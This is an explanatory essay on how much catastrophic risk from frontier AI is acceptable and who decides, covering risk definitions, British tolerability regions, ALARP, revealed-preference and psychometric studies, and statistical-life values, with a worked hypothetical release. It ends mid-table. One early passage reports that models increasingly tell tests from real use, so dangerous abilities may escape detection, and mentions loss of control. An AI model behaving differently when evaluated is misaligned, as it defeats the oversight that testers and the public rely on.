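# How much catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, and who decides

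## What does it mean to say that a risk is acceptable?

In engineering, law and public policy, acceptable risk is the level of risk that an organisation or a society will take in return for some benefit. The idea has a long history in several industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that regulators of nuclear power, aviation, shipping and spaceflight require or recommend explicit limits on the likelihood and severity of accidents.

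The same issue now arises for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Many researchers and governments fear that such models could contribute to a catastrophe, that is, an event or linked series of events that causes mass death or damage on a comparable scale. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The commitment did not specify how much risk is too much. The companies were to decide that themselves, although most of the people who would be harmed are not their customers, staff or shareholders.

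### Risk and residual risk

In ordinary speech "risk" can mean a chance, a danger or the damage itself. Safety engineers use the word more narrowly. Their standard definition comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and usually cited as Guide 51. It defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Harm includes injury and damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is anything that could cause harm. A tank of chlorine, for example, is a hazard, and the risk from it depends on how likely a leak is, how much damage a leak would do, how many people live downwind and whether they could get away in time.

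ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard known as ISO 31000, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which may be good or bad. This suits a company whose new product might sell much worse or much better than expected. It suits catastrophic risk from AI less well, because the standard concerns risks that organisations face, and a release could endanger many people outside the company while barely threatening the developer's own objectives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the sequence of steps in risk management from ISO 31000 but prefers Guide 51 for the content, since the main aim with frontier AI is to protect human life. Guide 51's narrower definition counts only harm as risk, and benefits are considered afterwards, when somebody decides how much risk they justify.

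Safeguards rarely remove a risk altogether, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. Even if a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its outputs, monitors its users and guards it against theft, some chance of serious harm remains. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), whose text is identical to ISO's vocabulary of risk terms, adds that residual risk can include unidentified risk. This matters for AI models because testers may miss an ability that users later find.

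Risk tolerance is the greatest amount of risk that an organisation or society will take, stated in words or numbers. A tolerance stated as a likelihood paired with a severity of harm is a risk threshold. A risk acceptance criterion is any rule that sets the conditions under which somebody may take a risk. This term is broader than risk tolerance because a criterion need not specify an amount of risk. For example, a criterion could be "Proceed only with the agreement of everyone exposed."

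### Tolerable, acceptable and zero

Guide 51 treats "tolerable risk" and "acceptable risk" as synonyms for a level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". British regulators distinguish the two terms, and their usage has spread well beyond Britain. This usage goes back to a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. In his 1986 report, the inquiry's head, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed nuclear installations, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

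In HSE's sense, people tolerate a risk when they live with it to get a benefit and are confident that somebody is controlling it properly. They do not regard the risk as negligible, and they expect those in charge to keep it under review and reduce it further where they can. A risk is acceptable when people are prepared to take it more or less as it is. Lightning is an example. HSE put the yearly chance of being killed by it at one in ten million, and people take a few simple precautions but do not otherwise change their behaviour. Road traffic was only a tolerable risk, killing more than 5,000 people a year in Britain when HSE was writing. People went on driving, but they also passed traffic laws and redesigned roads.

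HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* later extended the scheme from nuclear power to workplace and industrial hazards generally. It has three regions. At the top are risks that HSE regards as unacceptable whatever the benefits, save in exceptional cases. At the bottom are "broadly acceptable" risks, which usually call for no further special effort. HSE calls the risks in between tolerable, meaning that society as a whole is willing to live with them, although some of the people exposed may still object to having them imposed. The boundaries also move, since a society may tolerate risks in wartime that it would refuse in peacetime.

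The two vocabularies differ less in practice than they seem to, because Guide 51 also calls for a review of the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable. The British usage still has an advantage for AI because it distinguishes between claiming that a risk is worth bearing for now and claiming that it is small enough to leave alone. A developer could have good grounds for the first claim without having any for the second.

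Society has to decide which risks are acceptable because it cannot eliminate risk altogether. HSE said there is no such thing as "nil risk", since a person who stays at home to avoid the traffic may die in a house fire. ISO/IEC Guide 51 says that every product involves some hazard and therefore some residual risk. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Because the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, the guide advises drafters to avoid the word where they can and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Many duties in British law apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", because nobody could fulfil a duty to guarantee absolute safety.

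A developer can eliminate the risk from releasing a particular model by not releasing it. Risk managers call this risk avoidance, and HSE's top region exists because it is sometimes the right choice. But no decision about release eliminates risk overall. In ISO's vocabulary, taking an opportunity and not taking it are both sources of risk, and an unreleased model does nothing for medical research or the defence of computer networks. Whether to give up such benefits depends on how large they are and how large the risk is, so the decision still requires a criterion.

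### How AI could cause a catastrophe

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, covers the three routes to catastrophe that dominate the discussion: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. AI models can supply information about biological and chemical weapons, including details of pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, but it is still hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment holds attackers back. Models can also find flaws in software and write malicious code, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use them for cyberattacks. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. According to the report, which uses evidence published before December 2025, the systems of that time lacked the capabilities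 for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also reports that models had more often begun to distinguish tests from real use, so testers might fail to detect a dangerous ability before release.

### Releasing a model accepts a risk

Releasing a model involves a decision about risk even if none of these routes is likely. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they start a large training run or deploy a model. In their example, a company's release raises by 0.01 per cent the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. A company that goes ahead has treated that increase as worth taking, even if it never tried to estimate the figure.

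In 2025, several developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. The developers added safeguards and released the models. Whether or not the safeguards made the remaining danger trivial, each developer accepted that risk on behalf of everyone such a weapon might reach.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance. The policies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without tying them to measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer that states no tolerance still defines acceptable risk implicitly through its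 choice of safeguards, but outsiders have trouble scrutinising that definition. An explicit tolerance would also make it easier to notice when a company relaxed its standards. The grades apply only to published documents, so a company may have firmer limits in private, though these would be hard for outsiders to check.

A developer that says it has accepted no risk because its model is harmless is estimating that the residual risk is close to zero. That estimate may be correct, but other people can ask what evidence supports it. ISO's vocabulary defines "risk acceptance" as an *informed* decision to take a particular risk. By that standard, a developer that releases a model without investigating the danger has imposed a risk without properly accepting it.

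### Four families of criteria

Rules for deciding when somebody may take a risk fall into four broad families:

- A fixed limit rules out any activity whose estimated risk is above a stated level.
- A duty to reduce requires whoever creates a risk to keep lowering it until further effort would be out of proportion to the gain, the best-known version being ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable".
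- A comparison with a baseline permits a new activity if it adds little or no risk to what exists already, as in the principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as good as the current state of the art.
- A consent rule permits a risk if the people exposed to it have agreed to bear it.

Regulators often combine a limit on risk with a duty to reduce risk below that limit, as HSE's scheme does. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on risk, as HSE notes, so without a limit a sufficiently profitable activity could justify almost any danger to the people near it. The duty to reduce gives operators a reason to keep improving once they are safely under the limit.

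Frontier AI developers have mostly relied instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. Koessler and colleagues count these as a distinct type of acceptance criterion, because the thresholds set conditions for going ahead but don't measure risk directly. Many developers also compare a new model with a baseline, but Ziosi and colleagues found that the baselines vary and include human performance, the company's previous model and competitors' models.

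The choice between fixed limits, cost-benefit weighing and consent rules is partly a moral one, though regulators and companies seldom say so. HSE traces fixed limits to the idea that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Cost-benefit weighing is based on the total good and harm, while consent rules give priority to people's authority over what happens to them. People who agree on all the facts about a model could therefore still disagree about whether to release it.

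### A hypothetical release

An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a developer is about to release a model in a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States. With all safeguards in place, the release would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 1,000 people in that country. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths per year:

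1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1

An expected 0.1 deaths a year averages one death per decade, but in almost every year the release would kill nobody, and very rarely it would kill a thousand people at once. The chance of at least one such event in ten years is just under 1 in 1,000. An activity that reliably killed one person every ten years would have the same expected toll, although many people would feel quite differently about it.

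The example leaves out most of what makes real cases hard. Its probability is known, whereas Koessler and colleagues describe present estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable. It also includes only one size of disaster and none of the model's benefits.

Even so, the four families lead to different tests for the release. Under a fixed limit, the result depends on whether the limit applies to each resident's chance of death, the chance of the event, or the expected number of deaths. Under a duty to reduce risk, the developer would have to add the next available safeguard or justify leaving it out. If one more measure could halve the chance of the event, it would prevent 0.05 expected deaths a year, and the developer could omit it only by showing that its cost was out of all proportion to that gain. Comparison with a baseline depends on what other models already make possible. If a rival's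 model offers attackers much the same help, this release may add less than 1 in 10,000 to the chance of the event, though the country as a whole is no safer. No developer can obtain consent from 340 million people one at a time, so a consent rule either forbids the release or allows some institution to agree on their behalf.

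## What do people's past choices show about the risks they accept?

The risks people already take may show which new ones they would accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, pursued this idea in *Social benefit versus technological risk* (*Science*, 1969). He used American accident statistics to estimate how much danger the public would accept in return for a given benefit. He hoped the answer would help set safety levels for new technologies.

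Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference because it relies on what people do rather than what they say. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that Starr assumed society had reached, by trial and error, an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of established activities. If he was right, the death rate from driving shows roughly how much risk of death people will accept in order to drive.

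### Starr's curves

For each activity, Starr estimated the risk of death and the yearly benefit per person in dollars. The benefits were hard to estimate. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reports that he valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, almost a quarter of US output per head, by considering how much the economy would lose without it. He then plotted risk against benefit and drew separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities. The involuntary group included driving and commercial flying, although many people choose both.

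Starr drew three tentative conclusions. For the same benefit, the public seemed to accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones, such as food preservatives. Acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. People also seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. More and more Americans had taken up driving as it became safer, and its risk had levelled off slightly below the risk from disease.

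Other writers treated these figures almost as laws of behaviour, despite Starr's caveats. Otway and Cohen tested them by fitting new curves to his data. Risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to roughly the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would therefore justify about 3.5 times the voluntary risk and 64 times the involuntary risk. The involuntary curve had only four points. Starr had placed one of these, natural hazards, arbitrarily because floods and earthquakes have no benefit to measure. The two new curves also crossed, so no single ratio such as 1,000 could describe the gap between them.

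Starr had found further support for the cube rule in miners' pay, which was higher where accidents were more common. Otway and Cohen pointed out that most of a miner's wage pays for the work itself. After they subtracted $2 an hour for basic pay, the rest rose roughly in proportion to the risk. Larger coal mines also tended to pay better than small ones despite having fewer accidents, so danger could not be the only influence on wages. The estimates of benefit were just as uncertain. Using the output of the utility industry, Otway and Cohen valued electricity at no more than about $100 per person, a tenth of Starr's figure.

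Even better accident records would show only how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people believed it to be, and someone who underestimates a risk has hardly accepted its true size. The records also wouldn't show why people took part. Disposable income in the United States grew about fourfold after inflation while car travel grew about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving simply because they could now afford a car. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk were important to whether people accepted it, but they doubted that anyone could extract a simple formula from the statistics.

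### Asking people directly

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues, psychologists in Oregon, tried a different method in 1978. They used questionnaires to ask 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants also said how much safer each one would have to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could become and still be acceptable. Psychologists call this approach psychometric because it measures attitudes.

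The participants then rated each risk on nine scales, which *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists. These covered:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- how soon it kills
- how well the people exposed understand it
- how well scientists understand it
- how far the people exposed can control it
- how new it is
- whether it kills one person at a time or many at once
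- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
- how likely the consequences are to be fatal.

The answers contradicted Starr's central assumption. Participants thought that most current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived had little relation to the benefits. They did allow higher risks for more beneficial activities, which supports part of Starr's account, but voluntariness was only one of several influences on the risks they would accept. In a later review, Slovic and colleagues also listed familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge and the potential for catastrophe. The participants belonged to one civic organisation and did not represent the public as a whole, though later surveys of other groups found broadly similar patterns.

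Many of the nine ratings rose and fell together. For example, people who called a risk voluntary also tended to call it controllable and well understood. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding such groupings, reduced the ratings to two main factors, which Slovic described for a wide scientific audience in *Perception of risk* (1987). One factor, dread, covers risks that people find frightening, uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. The other, unfamiliarity, covers risks that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. Some studies found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

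Of these, dread best predicted what the public wanted. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths per year much more closely than the public's did. Laypeople who were asked to estimate yearly deaths came fairly close to the technical estimates, so factual error does not fully explain the difference. Slovic and colleagues concluded that some disputes arise because experts and the public mean different things by "risk". A safety engineer can therefore be right about a technology's expected death toll and still not have answered the public's objection to it.

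Researchers disagree about how well the two factors describe perceived risk. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, and that repeated results prove little when nearly all the studies share the same flawed method. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, found that the nine ratings explained about 82 per cent of the variation in perceived risk across 1,004 hazards. However, they were predicting each hazard's average rating, which hides disagreements between individuals. The dread factor emerged clearly in their data, but the unfamiliarity factor did not. *Public health crisis as a stress test* likewise found that ratings of COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines did not always group into the two factors.

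There is little direct evidence on where AI falls. Hussain and colleagues had people rate artificial intelligence on all nine scales, but they analyzed how people perceive hazards in general. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 AI experts about 71 uses or effects of AI. In judging overall value, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much. The survey did not measure dread or unfamiliarity, but its results suggest that experts could approve of an application the public would reject, even if the two groups agreed on its risks and benefits.

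An AI-assisted pandemic has most of the features that evoke dread, since it could kill many people who had no control over their exposure. A chatbot that helps with homework has few of them, so how people rate "AI" may depend on which example comes to mind. Familiarity with AI may not reassure people much. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans' views of AI science did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more of them used AI. Their strongest concern was unintended consequences.

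### People choose options, and risks come with them

Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Acceptable Risk* (1981), arguing that, strictly speaking, people never accept a risk by itself. They choose an option, with its benefits, costs and risks, because they prefer it to the alternatives.

A patient may agree to an operation with a 2 per cent chance of death if the disease would otherwise probably be fatal. If an equally effective drug with a 0.1 per cent chance of death then becomes available, the same patient will refuse the operation. The operation's risk and the patient's attitude to danger have not changed, but there is now a better alternative. The original decision therefore does not show that the patient finds a 2 per cent chance of death acceptable in general.

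The same mistake is easy to make with Starr's data. A commuter who drives to work in a town without buses has chosen driving over unemployment, and might use a safer form of transport if there were one. On this view, no level of risk is acceptable in all circumstances, because the best choice always depends on the alternatives. The best choice may not be the safest one, if a slightly riskier option brings much greater benefits.

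Regulators still have practical reasons to want a general number. Fischhoff, in a later article also titled *Acceptable Risk*, called the acceptable level of risk perhaps the most widely sought quantity in managing hazardous technologies. A company whose technology posed less risk than that level could carry on without worrying further. A fixed limit also saves regulators from repeating the whole argument for every product and makes it harder for companies to claim special circumstances. These are good reasons to adopt a limit as a policy, but they do not show that the public has already accepted every risk below it.

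By this argument, an AI developer should consider the options between immediate release and never releasing, such as waiting for better safeguards or giving access to a small group of vetted users. If one of these would keep most of the benefit at much lower risk, the case for immediate release is weak even if its risk is below some general limit.

### What governments pay to save a life

If society had reached a nearly optimal balance, a dollar spent on safety would save about as many years of life in one field as in another. If it saved more in one field, governments could prevent additional deaths by moving money there, without spending more overall. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected evidence that can be used to test this. They converted cost estimates for 587 measures in the United States, including vaccinations,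 seat belts and controls on industrial chemicals, to dollars per year of life saved.

The costs varied enormously. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. The median, in 1993 dollars, was $42,000 overall, but it differed greatly by type of measure:

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
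| Injury prevention | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2.8 million |

In a follow-up study in 1996, Tengs and John Graham examined 185 measures for which they could estimate national costs and effects. Each year, the country was spending about $21 billion on them and preventing about 57,000 deaths. Tengs and Graham calculated that spending the same sum on the most cost-effective measures could have prevented about 60,000 more deaths a year.

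For comparison, regulators set a value of a statistical life, which is the sum they will spend to prevent one expected death. It is not a price on any particular person's life. Suppose that 10,000 workers each receive an extra $1,000 a year for accepting an additional 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death. Together they receive $10 million for one expected death, and that sum is the value of a statistical life. American agencies rely heavily on wage studies of this kind, in which researchers use Starr's basic idea but try to adjust for other differences between jobs and workers. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $13.7 million for 2024. The British figure for road safety, which comes from surveys of what people would pay for small reductions in risk, was a little over £2 million in the early 2020s. Higher American incomes explain only part of the gap, and much of the rest comes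 from the different methods.

In the hypothetical release described earlier, one more safeguard would prevent 0.05 expected deaths a year. That benefit is worth $685,000 a year at the American value and £100,000 a year at £2 million per death. On this simple test, spending the equivalent of $400,000 a year on the safeguard would be justified in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

Some of the spread in costs may reflect things that people reasonably care about rather than irrational government. Patients usually agree to medical treatment, whereas few people agree to breathe a factory's emissions, and a government may fairly demand more from a company that endangers its neighbours than from a hospital treating its patients. Pollution controls also prevent illness and protect wildlife, which a count of years of life leaves out. Tengs and colleagues also discounted future years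 of life at 5 per cent a year, so a year of life saved 20 years from now appears to cost about 2.7 times as much as one saved today. This makes measures that prevent slow-growing cancers look much more expensive.

In 2002, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling raised a different objection, that regulators had never adopted most of the toxin controls in the follow-up study, so their high costs did not show that the government was wasting money on them. This undermines the popular claim that environmental rules were causing 60,000 deaths a year. It is a weaker defense of the overall pattern, because the country was still not using many cheap ways to save lives.

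Dread and consent could justify some extra spending, but probably not differences this large. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE doubled its usual value for preventing a death when the cause was cancer, because people seemed willing to pay more to avoid it. The median toxin control cost almost 150 times as much per year of life saved as the median medical measure. Costs also varied by several orders of magnitude within each category, where the hazards were more alike. Much of this variation probably arose because separate agencies worked under different laws, with little effort to compare results. Past spending is therefore a poor guide to how much risk the public will accept, although the public's reasons for treating some deaths differently deserve weight.

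### Comparing AI with risks people already bear

People nonetheless compare new technologies with familiar dangers. Starr proposed limits for nuclear power on this basis, as Khlaaf and West (2025) recount in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. His upper limit was a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 per person, which he equated with the risks people normally accept in everyday life. His more ambitious design target was about a hundredth of the smallest risk everyone faces from natural hazards.

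A German principle known as minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, turns the comparison into a formal rule. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it as one way of setting a safety target. "Endogenous" mortality here means deaths connected with technology and human activity, such as work, transport and sport, and excludes deaths from illness and congenital conditions. In developed countries this death rate is lowest among children aged about 5 to 15, for whom the standard gives a figure of 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system should not add noticeably to it. The standard assumes that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and allows each a twentieth of the total:

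2/10,000 ÷ 20 = 1/100,000 per person per year

The rule's strengths are that it uses the group with the lowest death rate as its reference and accounts for the way many small risks add up. But it is lenient for a technology that reaches a whole country. Among 340 million people, the limit would allow an average of 3,400 deaths a year from a single system, which is 34,000 times the 0.1 expected deaths a year from the hypothetical release. The basic limit would even allow a yearly 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone in the country at once, though the standard lowers the limit for systems that could kill more than about 100 people in one accident.

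The rule also has no test of benefit, so it allows a trivial gadget as much risk as a railway. Its starting point, 2 in 10,000, is an estimate of how many children died, and no parliament decided that it was the right number. German children of that age now die at a lower rate than that from all causes combined.

People can face a risk without having accepted it. HSE used Britain's road deaths as its example of a tolerable risk. By 2024 they had fallen to about 1,600 a year, less than a third of the level when HSE was writing. The earlier death rate was not the public's settled preference, because the country was trying to reduce it.

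Pandemics and natural disasters are even weaker evidence of acceptance. People cannot avoid living with viruses and earthquakes, and they get nothing in return for the danger, which is why Starr could not place natural hazards on his axis of benefits. Proposals to judge AI risk against humanity's natural extinction rate face the same difficulty. Governments spend money on vaccines and flood defences to reduce natural risks, and a company does not have permission to add to those risks just because they already exist.

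Defenders of benchmarking can reply that consistency matters. A country that tolerates about 40,000 road deaths a year, as the United States does, seems to have little reason to spend heavily on preventing a tenth of one expected death from AI. This is a fair warning against spending without limit on tiny risks, but the country could also become more consistent by doing more to prevent road deaths. Almost any single AI release would also look small beside the road toll. A release 1,000 times as dangerous as the hypothetical one would add only 100 expected deaths a year, or a quarter of 1 per cent of that toll. Road deaths can also be counted and are fairly steady from year to year, whereas the risk of an AI catastrophe is an uncertain estimate, and the catastrophe could be far larger than any previous accident.

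Comparing a new technology's risk with an existing one is most persuasive when the technology would replace the source of the existing risk. If driverless cars killed fewer people per mile than human drivers, switching to them could reduce total deaths, whereas an AI model that helps attackers make weapons adds to existing dangers. Even when AI would replace people, Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a safety standard for critical systems, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. They also note that Starr wanted technical experts to measure risks and elected governments to decide which ones the public should bear.

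## How much risk may be imposed on one person, and when may reduction stop?

Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills one particular person. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE used it to put figures on the boundaries between its three regions:

- For workers, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable, except for a few unusual groups.
- For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year.
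- For both, a yearly risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

A risk between the upper and lower boundaries is tolerable only if whoever creates it has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

HSE intends these figures as guidelines to be applied with common sense. The upper limits rarely affect decisions, because HSE set them with the most dangerous kinds of work in mind and most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in accidents at work. Averages can hide people in unusual danger, so assessors imagine hypothetical people with high exposure. For a nuclear site, one might be a child who never leaves the nearest house, and another might be someone who eats large amounts of the local food that the site's discharges affect most.

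Each limit covers all hazards together, so a company has to set lower targets for single accidents. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues say in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry often gets such points wrong.

### Where one in a million came from

The one-in-a-million figure has an older history in American food law. A 1958 provision, the Delaney clause, banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. Congress later let farmers give livestock cancer-causing drugs if an approved test found no residue in the meat. One of these drugs was DES, a synthetic hormone used to fatten cattle. As chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how sensitive the test should be. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* recounts that the agency considered some cancer risks too small to worry about,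 so the test only had to detect residues that posed a larger risk.

For the calculation, the FDA used a method that the cancer researchers Mantel and Bryan had published in 1961. They defined "virtual safety" as a risk of 1 in 100 million, a level they admitted was arbitrary. In a 1977 rule on drug residues, the FDA chose a level 100 times higher, 1 in a million, and described it as "of insignificant public health concern". For comparison, it put the yearly risk of dying in a motor accident at about 1 in 4,000. The 1-in-a-million level spread to other fields, and *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) described it as a common standard for cleaning up hazardous waste sites.

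HSE's figure of 1 in a million is a risk per year, which comes to about 70 in a million over a 70-year lifetime. American agencies often mean 1 in a million over the whole lifetime, according to a University of Delaware teaching note, so their figure permits much less risk. The American figure is also usually an upper bound, so the true risk is probably much lower and could be zero, according to Open University course material. An AI developer's best guess of 1 in a million would not have that margin of safety.

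American regulators did not apply the figure everywhere. They accepted individual risks of about 3 in 1,000 from the emissions of zinc-oxide plants and some lead smelters, according to the National Academies.

HSE defended its boundary of one in a million per year by comparing it with everyday risks. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's yearly risk of death from all causes is about 1 in 100, so an extra one in a million is 10,000 times smaller. People willingly run risks of that size when they use gas, electricity and aircraft. These comparisons support a boundary near one in a million, but they could equally support one three times higher or lower. A round number is still a reasonable policy choice, as long as people don't treat it as a scientific finding.

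### When is a risk too small to matter?

Lawyers and regulators call a risk *de minimis* if it is too small to deserve attention. The main argument for such a category is that attention and money are limited. An inspector who spends a month on a trivial hazard has a month less for a serious one.

Radiation limits show how far a regulator can take the pursuit of small risks. Radiation safety rules assume that each sievert, a unit of radiation dose, adds 5 per cent to a person's chance of dying of cancer. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, combined this assumption with HSE's one-in-a-million boundary:

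1/1,000,000 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

A transatlantic flight gives a passenger about four times that dose, and the average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all from nature and medicine. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which the British government commissioned, criticises this target as far too strict. In one of its examples, a reactor designer added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

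The main argument against ignoring small risks is that they add up. If each of 340 million people bears a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, about 340 of them will die every year. If one person is exposed to a thousand activities that each carry this risk, the combined risk is about 1 in 1,000, which is HSE's limit for workers. A company could also divide a dangerous project into parts whose individual risks fall below the boundary. ONR tries to prevent this by expecting operators to consider a site's overall risk.

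ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* explains that operators have a legal duty under British law to reduce even a broadly acceptable risk, but that inspectors will not usually press them to do so. The one-in-a-million boundary therefore mainly determines how inspectors spend their time. The Taskforce wants a presumption that operators have done enough once a risk is broadly acceptable, unless there are compelling reasons to think otherwise. That would do little harm around a site with few neighbours, but it could excuse hundreds of deaths a year from a technology that reaches a whole country.

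### Why the hypothetical release passes

The hypothetical AI release described earlier has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people in a country of 340 million. If everyone is equally exposed, each person's yearly risk is the expected number of deaths divided by the population:

0.1 ÷ 340,000,000 ≈ 3 in 10 billion

This is about 3,400 times below HSE's broadly acceptable level and 340,000 times below its limit for the public. Unequal exposure might not change the result. Even if all the deaths were certain to fall in one city of a million people, each resident's risk would be 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the broadly acceptable level.

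The release would meet the public limit even if the disaster were certain to happen every year, because killing 1,000 of the country's residents annually would give each resident a risk of about 3 in a million. At the original probability of 1 in 10,000, an event could kill 3.4 million people before the average individual risk rose above the broadly acceptable level.

A chemical plant with the same expected death toll could easily fail the test. If the plant had only 100 neighbours and they bore all of the 0.1 expected deaths a year, each would face a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the public limit. Regulators designed the individual criterion to catch this unfair concentration of danger. It doesn't measure how many people share a risk or whether they would all die together.

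HSE recognised this limitation, noting that the average risk to each person could be low while the total across the population was unacceptable, as the public reaction to a railway disaster can show. It also gave the example of domestic gas, which killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year. This was below the broadly acceptable level, but HSE took firm action because some landlords were endangering tenants to save the cost of simple safety checks. HSE has a separate criterion for industrial accidents that could kill many people at once.

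A limit on individual risk could still be useful for AI systems that endanger identifiable people, such as a system that controls machinery beside factory workers. But for a catastrophe that could strike almost anyone, meeting that limit is very little evidence that a release is acceptable.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The usual interpretation of the duty to reduce risk comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The employer may omit a precaution only if it can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice is only somewhat greater than the benefit.

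ONR reduces the test to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't it do so? In practice, an operator goes through several steps:

1. It adopts the relevant good practice for its kind of hazard.
2. It lists further options, starting with the safest and including partial measures and combinations.
3. It estimates how much each option would reduce the risk and what it would cost in money, time and trouble.
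4. It adopts the safest option that does not involve a grossly disproportionate sacrifice.
5. It repeats the exercise as knowledge, technology or circumstances change.

For familiar hazards, the first step is often enough. Good practice means practice that satisfies the law, which may be less than the best available. It can come from official codes, regulators' guidance, technical standards or the established habits of an industry. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even if people use the machine only briefly. HSE assumes that whoever formally adopted the practice has already balanced its costs against the risk. An operator may choose another method, but ONR does not usually accept a lower standard of protection.

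Cost-benefit analysis becomes more useful where good practice is missing, out of date or hard to apply. It can support an argument about ALARP but cannot be the whole argument, and HSE does not let companies use it to undermine existing standards. An operator also may not use it to justify a risk in the unacceptable region.

No court has said how far a cost must exceed the benefit to count as grossly disproportionate, and HSE has no formula. Inspectors use rules of thumb from HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. These suggest that costs may be up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the factor is about 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. The Taskforce reports that the nuclear industry uses a factor of 10 at the upper boundary of tolerable risk and 1 at the lower.

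### How much spending the duty would justify

The most that a developer would have to spend on a safeguard each year is:

expected deaths prevented × value of a statistical life × disproportion factor

A perfect safeguard would prevent all 0.1 expected deaths a year from the hypothetical release. The table uses the American value of a statistical life of $13.7 million and a British value of £2 million.

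| Disproportion factor | Yearly spending at the American value | Yearly spending at the British value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.37 million | £200,000 |
| 2 | $2.74 million | £400,000 |
| 10 | $13.7 million | £2 million |

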